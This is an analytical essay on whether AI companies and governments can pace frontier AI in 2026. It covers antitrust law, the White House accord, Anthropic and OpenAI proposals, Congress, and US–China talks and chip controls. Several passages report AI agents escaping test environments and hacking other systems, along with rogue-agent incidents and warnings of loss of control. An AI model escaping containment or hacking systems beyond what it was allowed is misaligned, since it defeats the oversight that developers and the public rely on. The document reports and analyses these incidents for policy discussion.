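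Who is right depends first on how far ahead the two companies are. In September, Romero agreed with Sacks that two American companies dominated the frontier and that others would struggle to catch up. Townhall endorsed Sacks's duopoly argument, but a few paragraphs later called AI one of the most competitive sectors in America. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Google says the last of them ranks first on an index of coding agents. Amodei estimates that American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones.

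Suppose Anthropic and OpenAI are three months ahead of everyone else, and nobody else slows down. If the two companies stop completely, the frontier stays where it is for three months, until a rival catches up and takes the lead. If they halve their speed instead, a rival catches up after six months, and AI is then three months behind where it would otherwise have been. Either way, the delay is about as long as their lead. It would be longer if the rivals depend on copying the leaders, since they would have less to copy.

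Sacks is therefore right that the two companies could slow the frontier without permission, by perhaps a few months. That delay matters, since Amodei fears a disaster within six to twelve months, but it is much shorter than the year or two he hopes for. Even if all the American companies stopped, they could not gain that much time unless China also slowed down or fell further behind.

### What antitrust law forbids

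An agreement between the companies would remove the fear that one would use the other's pause to get ahead, but it might be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits, under what is called the rule of reason. But they condemn a few kinds of agreement outright, without hearing any justification, such as agreements between competitors to limit output. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a court could see a joint pause as an agreement to limit output.

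The legal risk depends on how the developers arrange the pause. Felstead considers a scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer stops work when its model fails a test for dangerous abilities, and other developers then stop work on similar models. If each developer decides for itself, perhaps under public pressure, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If each signs a separate contract with a common auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses, this is easier to defend but still lets one developer's failure restrict another's output. A formal agreement between the developers is the riskiest. A pause works only if they commit to it, notify one another, check compliance and punish cheating, but these same features would help a plaintiff prove an unlawful agreement.

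Appealing to safety might not help. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks courts might be more sympathetic to arguments about catastrophic risks to people who are not the companies' customers, but a company's lawyers would have to plan for years of litigation and triple damages. A friendly administration could not remove the legal risk altogether, because state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still sue.

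So Sacks's advice is lawful if each company decides separately, but legally risky if they "agree", as he put it. In the same post he told them to stop pretending that they needed an antitrust exemption. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) also calls the request for an exemption a ruse, and proposes a structure for safety talks instead. The suspicion is reasonable, since competitors allowed to discuss how fast to improve their products could also use the talks to keep prices up. Felstead also opposes a general exemption, but wants a narrow one with conditions. The cleanest remedy would be a law requiring every frontier developer to stop when its models reach certain abilities, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Federal agencies could also explain in advance how they would treat a pause for safety, and they have opened an inquiry into their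 guidance on collaboration between competitors.

However, each company can legally stop on its own, publish its reasons and let outsiders check that it has stopped, so the law does not explain everything the companies failed to do.

### The White House accord of 29 September

On 29 September Trump gathered the heads of the industry at the White House. He and six of them signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chip company Nvidia.

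The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its main terms. The companies agreed to four layers of checks:

- internal controls on what models can do and how well they are aligned, during training as well as after release, including controls to stop them hacking other systems;
- an internal team to make sure that those controls work;
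- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

The signatories also promised to meet regularly to set standards. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, they accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, and said they would take the steps in any case.

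None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop its models. If an auditor finds that the controls are not working, the accord commits the company to fix the problem, but not to stop training while it does so. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that the accord also sets no penalties and does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised self-regulation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

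The accord still had some value. Zuckerberg, who had not led the calls for a slowdown, described it as a significant step that the head of every major American laboratory had committed to several layers of audits. If companies do let auditors watch their training, governments will find it easier to set limits later, because auditors will already be able to check whether companies comply. But the accord starts from the principle that each company is responsible for developing its own technology safely, and the companies had asked for help because they thought individual responsibility would not be enough.

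### The proposals of 30 November

Two months later the companies tried again. On 30 November Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines a law. He still thought that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believed that people can build AI safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

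His law would rest on five principles. Companies would have to assess a frontier model's risks before training it, using it internally or releasing it. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models for dangers such as hacking, biological weapons and loss of control, and the government could block training, internal use or release, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). Every frontier company would have to accept embedded evaluators. The law would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, and would stop companies from training or deploying models beyond certain levels of ability until safety and security had improved to match.

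Under the speed limit, a company that finished a new frontier model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. People would use that time to study the model. Even if AI became able to build its successor instantly, a 90-day wait would allow only about four generations a year, and a 60-day wait about six. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait, which exempts safety research and would allow 26 generations a year.

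On the same day, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, a memo by Altman and Brockman. They propose limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people, which could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Developers would also have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold of ability. Altman and Brockman favour measuring ability by perplexity, a statistic for how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. They say the first threshold should depend on monitorability, or whether people can still follow what a model is doing.

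The two companies disagree about who should enforce the limits. Amodei wrote that only a legal mandate could ensure that everyone complied. OpenAI had said in June that democratic governments should determine the rules, but its November memo proposes shared standards among developers and does not mention legislation. Altman and Brockman write that "society must answer" the question of how far AI should surpass human intelligence, but they do not name a body that could answer it. They also write that OpenAI would give up superintelligence if building it meant humanity lost control of its future. But by their own account, OpenAI makes such decisions without knowing what its rivals are doing. For now, then, OpenAI would also judge whether humanity was still in control.

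Google DeepMind was less specific. According to *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), Hassabis backed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep AI under human control. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said there was "no path forward without regulation".

### What the companies held back and what they continued

Besides writing essays, the companies said that by the end of November they had taken the steps in the table, none of which was required by law.

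| When | Company | Step |
|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI | Paused model training after the Hugging Face incident |
| By early September | Anthropic | Paused training of unreleased models for several weeks |
| September | Anthropic, then OpenAI | Promised to admit embedded evaluators |
| September | OpenAI | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models |
| November | Anthropic | Put off the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January |
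| November | Anthropic | Held back the general release of newer frontier models until it could detect misuse better |
| November | Anthropic | Announced the 14-day wait before new models help to build others |

These steps show that the companies control their own part of AI development. By Rosenbacke and colleagues' test, an authority to stop becomes real once somebody has used it. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic's first pause followed two incidents involving its own models. Amodei says no particular incident caused the later six-week delay. OpenAI says its September pause came at "a real competitive cost".

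Anthropic kept growing despite the costs. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, lists the company's products alongside its warnings. Claude Opus 5.5 came out ten days after Amodei's first essay, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out ten days before Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. The listing raised a record $81 billion, according to the Associated Press in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. OpenAI prepared for its own listing, and Google released its four new models.

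A few weeks before the second essay, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The six-week delay did not halt all of Anthropic's work, but even if it had, the remaining 46 weeks at twice the old speed would bring 77% more progress than a full year at the old speed. Anthropic did show restraint by doing something later than it could have, but the delay offsets only a small part of the acceleration that Amodei gave as his first reason for slowing down.

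Outsiders also have to take much of it on trust. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the training run, and that the company will decide when its security and alignment work is good enough for the run to begin. Anthropic had already told investors in its filing of 26 October that it had put off training a new model for more than a month, and had warned them that safety measures could slow the company down relative to competitors. The filing is evidence that the delay happened, because a false statement in such a document is legally dangerous.

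Embedded evaluators could make later claims easier to check, but Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that they will while companies invite them voluntarily. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that banks accept supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He argues that evaluators who earn a fraction of what the Anthropic employees beside them earn will eventually apply for jobs there, and that evaluators who earn as much will depend on investors in the company. He compares the arrangement to Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen.

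There are already grounds for that worry. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Open Philanthropy, which has funded METR, was co-founded by Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Anthropic has also hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator, for $1 billion over five years. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports the idea but writes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the same access as employees, partly to protect trade secrets. However, METR did publish the finding that Anthropic had doubled its pace, which was awkward for a company calling for a slowdown.

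### Three explanations

Observers explained the companies' behavior in three ways. The first explanation is that the companies were sincere but faced a coordination problem, in which each would slow down if the others did. If so, companies should take small steps alone, match one another's steps when they can, and ask for rules that bind them all. Much of that happened. OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise on evaluators within hours, both companies paused for weeks but not for years, and Amodei asked for a law that would let the government block Anthropic's own training. Even the stock market listing fits, since a company that expects its rivals to continue needs money for computing.

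Companies were slow to do things that would barely have reduced their lead, and a coordination problem doesn't explain that. Anthropic could have published the original date of its training run and the conditions for starting it. According to a critic's list discussed in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the company had earlier removed from its safety policy its commitments to slow or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were under control. Dropping those commitments makes sense if only joint restraint works, but it also gave rivals less reason to expect restraint from Anthropic.

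The second explanation is that the companies want regulation because it would protect them from competitors, which economists call regulatory capture. Sacks took this view in September and repeated it after the November essay. He argued that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of assessments and audits, but the many businesses that build small custom models cannot. Karpf, who has very different politics, thinks Amodei consistently asks for the kind of regulation that gives Anthropic an advantage. Hot Air goes further and suspects that nearly all the organizations that would do the checking have ties to Anthropic.

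If every developer had to hire an evaluator as expensive as Accenture, at $200 million a year, few new companies could afford to reach the frontier, though Anthropic would spend only a quarter of 1% of what it raised from its listing. But Sacks's two complaints are hard to reconcile. In September he objected to policing competitors "who aren't even at the frontier", and a law aimed at frontier models need not cover them. The objection is stronger for companies that hope to reach the frontier later. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, said that rules written only for laboratories with many lawyers would keep other companies from joining them.

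If the request were an attempt at capture, Anthropic would also be expected to try to escape other people's control, and the evidence on this is mixed. Anthropic had shared a draft bill with Congress that would have overridden a good deal of state law and, according to Nathan Calvin, a critic of the draft, made it very hard for the federal government to block a company's systems. After the draft leaked, Amodei took nearly the opposite position. In his November essay, he asks Congress to leave states free to go further in most areas and says that obeying the new law should not protect a company from being sued. A firm seeking only protection from regulators and competitors would be unlikely to ask for either. Whether Anthropic lobbies for the essay's proposals or the draft's will be better evidence than the essay.

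Sacks said that if the two companies didn't slow down by themselves, everyone would know that they had only wanted to capture regulation. This test can't settle the matter, because companies in a real race would also refuse to slow down alone. His point about liability was better. A company whose model enables a devastating cyberattack could owe enormous damages, so it has a selfish reason to be careful even without new rules. Amodei agrees that liability should stay but thinks it insufficient. Liability can't deter a company from risking more harm than it could pay for, and nobody could sue after human extinction.

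Karpf mainly favors the third explanation, that the concern is genuine but comes second to ambition. He thinks Amodei believes what he writes. But in September Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and Karpf observed that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". If Karpf is right, we would expect companies to hold back when they lose little by it, keep their most valuable plans on schedule, and revise promises that get in the way. The autumn's product launches and the listing fit this explanation. The share price rose 15.9% on the day of the second essay, but this is at most weak evidence that investors did not treat the delay as a serious loss, because funds that track a major index had to buy the shares that day.

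Amodei has answered such criticism by arguing that Anthropic can pull the whole industry towards safer practices, in what he calls a "race to the top", and that this works best if Anthropic is in the lead. He has also listed decisions that lost the company money or time, including refusing to sell to companies based in China, the dispute with the Pentagon, and holding back Mythos from February to June, which he says probably gave up a significant part of a lead of several months. Mowshowitz accepts that these were large sacrifices, though he thinks that circumstances forced several of them. Four months is a much longer delay than six weeks, and it is hard to reconcile with the view that Anthropic holds back only when it has little to lose.

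The first and third explanations probably both hold. Ambition makes restraint harder, because a company that wants to lead has more to lose by waiting, and competition lets an ambitious person sincerely believe that waiting would achieve nothing. Capture explains the details of some proposals better than it explains the alarm. Coxon had nothing to gain from regulation that favoured Anthropic, and many signatories of the July letter worked for its competitors. The companies' motives matter less to the shared-interest premise than their actions. They said the danger could be catastrophic, they had the power to stop their own work, and they stopped parts of it for weeks.

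### The response in Congress

The AI companies were now asking for government authority over AI development, which removed one of the obstacles that had defeated California's bill. Congress was still slow to act. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, described the September accord as a statement of principles and voluntary commitments. Senator Mark Warner, the vice-chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, called Trump unserious about the risks, and other Democrats kept asking for stronger protections. According to Sacks, Bernie Sanders wanted to "shut it all down", which went further than Amodei or Altman had requested.

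The Frontier Act was the bill closest to the companies' proposals, and Anthropic had based its leaked draft on it. Mowshowitz thought the draft was stronger than the Frontier Act in some ways and weaker in others. He was not sure that passing the draft would be better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden state laws. So the disagreement was partly about whether a weak national law would leave the public with less control than it already had through the states.

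VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement in the eleven weeks from Amodei's first essay to the start of December. They report that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release, and that some want to stop training new ones entirely. Anthropic plans to begin training its next model in January, the month the new Congress meets, unless it decides it needs more time.

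## The United States, China and the rest of the world

If every American company stopped developing frontier AI, Chinese companies might catch up within a year, going by Amodei's estimate of the gap. A longer halt would need both governments to agree. The United Nations Security Council could in theory order one, since its decisions bind every member state, but the United States and China can each veto them. When the heads of American AI companies asked for a slowdown in September 2026, the US government refused and the Chinese government criticized the terms, and each cited the other as a reason.

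### Washington's refusal and Beijing's reply

The day after Amodei's first essay, reporters asked President Trump about the calls to slow down AI. He said that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). He blamed the alarm on unnamed "negative forces" and later wrote that the government already had enormous criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, also opposed a moratorium because he thought China would overtake the United States. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports that Trump called the warnings "a hoax" and asked when the leaders of any industry had ever requested rules that could bankrupt them. He also argued that winning would help deal with the risks, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Downplays Need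 to Check AI* (2026).

Trump was making two arguments that need separate answers. One is that the danger is a hoax, in which case nobody has to slow down, whatever China does. The other is that China would exploit any pause. If the danger is real, a deal that bound China would remove that objection. "Whoever wins AI, wins" is also close to the assumption behind Tan's model of a race.

Amodei had called cooperation with China necessary, but alongside the slowdown he had also urged Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and Beijing objected to that request. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the governance of AI (ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). The state-run Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook".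 China's commerce ministry took it as more proof that the United States wanted "technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026). A top Chinese security official had just published his own essay accusing "certain nations" of using their advantages in AI to hold back other countries' innovation (The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development*, 2026).

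Amodei's two requests are consistent from an American point of view, because a longer lead would let American companies slow down for longer before anyone overtook them. From a Chinese point of view, that lead is the threat. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked, in the ABC News story, what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to computing power. The Cold War partly answers her question, because Washington and its allies kept advanced technology from the Soviet Union for decades while negotiating limits on nuclear weapons with it. But the two sides had roughly equal arsenals when they agreed to those limits, whereas a freeze on AI today would leave China behind.

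China had set its own condition in August. A social media account linked to the state broadcaster wrote that the United States must first prove that its AI companies were subject to the same rules on safety, disclosure and audits, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). China agreed to talks even though Congress passed no such rules.

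### What the two governments put in writing

Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence, his preferred term for AI, "exactly where it is", and that China's position was the same (Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). Xi said at the White House that AI must always remain under human control. He also said that the two countries competed in AI but had even more reasons to cooperate, according to Global Times' *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-US relationship into action* (2026).

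Each government then published a list of results, and both lists contain the same two commitments on AI. The countries will hold a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, and they will set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Neither commitment requires anyone to slow AI development. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese wording, and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American fact sheet.

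Some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. The channel also depends on governments knowing about incidents. OpenAI took two months to understand what its agents were doing, and during that time an American official would have had nothing to report to Beijing.

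Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific countries. According to the Chinese account, Xi called for more coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). The account also reports that Trump called for cooperation, but it describes no specific mechanism, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) points out. The same day, Trump told the summit that the United States opposed any global regulation that could control or stifle AI.

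American officials went further after returning home. On 20 November Trump told reporters that super intelligence "may be too super" and that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". He gave no details of what these would be or when anyone would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Two months earlier, he had called the danger a hoax.

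The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC the same day that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as applying this first to "any military decisions" and then only to "major military actions". A drone choosing a single target on its own might break the first version but not the second. Voice of America reported that the agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. By contrast, both governments put it in writing when Joe Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

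Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department had also restricted China's remote access to advanced chips, including those in data centres abroad. Analysts cited in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new restrictions to test the détente.

### Signs of recognition in China

Johnson assumes that China would carry on if America stopped. That is less certain if China's leaders also think AI could kill them. In November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on the practical challenges of governing AI. It warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who follows Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in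 such an authoritative outlet.

The Qiushi essay was probably not an attempt to frighten Americans, because the journal is written mainly for party officials. A sceptic could still argue that talk of danger helps whichever country is behind, because the leading country has more to lose from a slowdown. The essay is better evidence of what officials are now allowed to say, and are perhaps supposed to think, than of what the leadership will do. On 3 November, China's economic planning agency announced that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system. Such standards could eventually be used to restrain AI development, but China has not announced any limit on how capable its models may become.

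Chinese experts and companies are also discussing loss of control openly. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) is a study led by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh for the China-based World Internet Conference, with contributors from Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and foreign universities. It lists deception, self-replication and loss of control over highly autonomous systems among the catastrophic risks, but treats crime, false information and failures of critical systems as more pressing. The study does not represent any government's position.

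### Who has the computing power

The United States has far more of the computing power that frontier AI needs than any other country. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, 2025) estimates that in March 2025 the United States had about 75% of the performance of the AI supercomputers in its dataset and China had 15%, leaving about 10% for all other countries combined. These shares are rough because the dataset covered only 10–20% of the world's total, and Chinese owners may have been more secretive than others.

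The largest American data centres still seem to have far more computing capacity than the largest Chinese ones. On 6 November 2026, the research group Epoch AI published an estimate that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. A training run that took three months with all of Colossus 2 would take about three and a half years at Horinger. China has plenty of electricity but lacks chips. Huawei makes far fewer than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work.

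Bessent said that the H200, a second-tier Nvidia chip, was still the most advanced one China could buy under licence. He said Chinese buyers had ordered few of them while they tried to develop their own, though he thought they were probably many years behind. Trump acknowledged that China will make its own chips if the United States withholds them.

These figures weaken Trump's case against slowing down, since a country with such a large lead in computing power could lose some of it and still be ahead. They do not refute his case, because computing power isn't the only thing that matters, as the success of Moonshot's Kimi K3 showed. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) describe a Chinese industry that is learning to work around its shortage of computing power, partly through open models.

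The United States could halt progress at the frontier of AI for a while by itself, but if China halted alone, American companies would keep advancing. Either government can prevent a lasting halt by refusing to join, so China can block one even though it couldn't slow frontier progress on its own.

### What other governments can do

Most governments have no frontier company to regulate, but several control parts of the chip supply or access to customers, both of which frontier companies need.

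| Who | Power over frontier AI | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Governments of the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan | Restrict sales of chips and the equipment to make them | Chips already installed keep working |
| European Commission | Restrict sales of AI models in the EU, and fine companies | Cannot stop training elsewhere |
| British government | Propose a pact; pass laws for companies based in Britain | Needs other countries to join |
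| UN scientific panel | Advise | Cannot give orders |

ASML in the Netherlands is the only company that makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of those chips, South Korean firms make much of the specialised memory used with them, and Japanese firms supply essential chemicals and tools. Belfield (2024) writes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that many steps in this chain have only one to three companies. Each of the sensitive goods that governments control to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons has 6 to 59 manufacturers, so chips should be easier to control than nuclear equipment.

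Belfield proposes using that control to reward safety. An international agency would certify how each country regulates frontier AI, and only certified countries could import the best chips. The plan works only if frontier training continues to need huge numbers of chips, and Belfield expects such institutions to take years or decades to build. Using the supply points just to stop development would be quicker but would still take time, because Colossus 2 would keep running even if TSMC closed tomorrow. The countries concerned also earn a great deal from AI, most of them rely on the United States for their defence, and ASML's machines contain American parts, so American export law applies to them.

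The European Union can act on its own. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has allowed the Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion, 500 times the largest fine under New York's law. By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as this month, after they disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems.

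The inquiries may show how far the EU's power extends beyond sales. Some lawyers argue that the Act's exemption for research covers internal tests like those during which the agents escaped. If they are right, the Commission can punish a company for selling an unsafe model but not for training one. Even if they are wrong, a company willing to give up its European customers could continue at home. Losing those customers would be expensive, so the threat may well make companies more careful, but it would not bind a government determined to win.

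Britain's call for a global pact, which Hassabis backed, is broader. So far it is only a proposal, and it gives no one the power to stop development or restrict sales. Britain does have some authority over Google DeepMind, a leading developer, because the company has its headquarters in London, though DeepMind's American parent company could move the work elsewhere.

The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in 2025. Its 40 experts assess the evidence on AI's risks and benefits but may not tell governments what to do, and its remit excludes military uses. A shared assessment can still matter, because it makes it harder for one government to dismiss a danger as another's propaganda. But many countries could do little with a warning. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh examined the preparedness of 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% (at most seven) had reasonably stable arrangements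 for reporting incidents and near misses.

Other countries can also choose whose AI to depend on. Asia Times (2026) reported that China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mainly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July. In a speech there, Xi called for a "just and equitable system" of global AI governance, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* (2026). Trump said in November that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. If he enforces this, fewer countries will have data centres on their own soil that their officials could switch off.

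### Whether a bargain between two governments would be humanity's decision

If the United States and China agreed to limit frontier AI and could check that both complied, only Americans, about 4% of humanity, would be able to vote out a government that made the deal. Chinese citizens cannot vote out their government, and about four fifths of the world's people live in neither country.

One view is that an agreement between the United States and China to limit misaligned AI would be good enough. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Radioactive fallout then declined, and children in Brazil and India were safer although their parents had no say in the decision. Over a hundred countries later joined the treaty. A limit on misaligned AI would protect outsiders in the same way, because a system that is never built cannot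 harm anyone. Insisting on a decision by all of humanity could mean waiting for an institution that nobody will build in time. The test ban also shows the risk of leaving countries out, since France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

The opposing view is that people whose safety depends on an agreement made by others do not control anything. The two leaders could lift the limits at their next summit, and a voter in Nigeria could not complain to any minister with the power to reverse the decision. The leaders might also agree that only their own governments may build the most powerful systems. That could prevent a takeover by AI but give two states an overwhelming advantage over everyone else, who would then be displaced by those states instead of by AI. Belfield argues that a joint project by the United States and its allies would be more legitimate than one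 run by large companies or a single state, but even a joint project would leave out most of the world.

The test-ban argument is persuasive for extinction, which outsiders and the two governments all want to avoid. It would be perverse to reject a deal that kept everyone alive because too few people had voted for it. The objection is stronger for the concentration of power, because the two governments could gain from the harm that others fear. Outsiders would have more control if they could inspect compliance and if lifting the limits required their consent. They would need something to bargain with, most obviously the chip supply, as developing countries did when the Montreal Protocol gave them money and extra time. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Japan, South Korea and the EU belong to the G20, but Taiwan does not.
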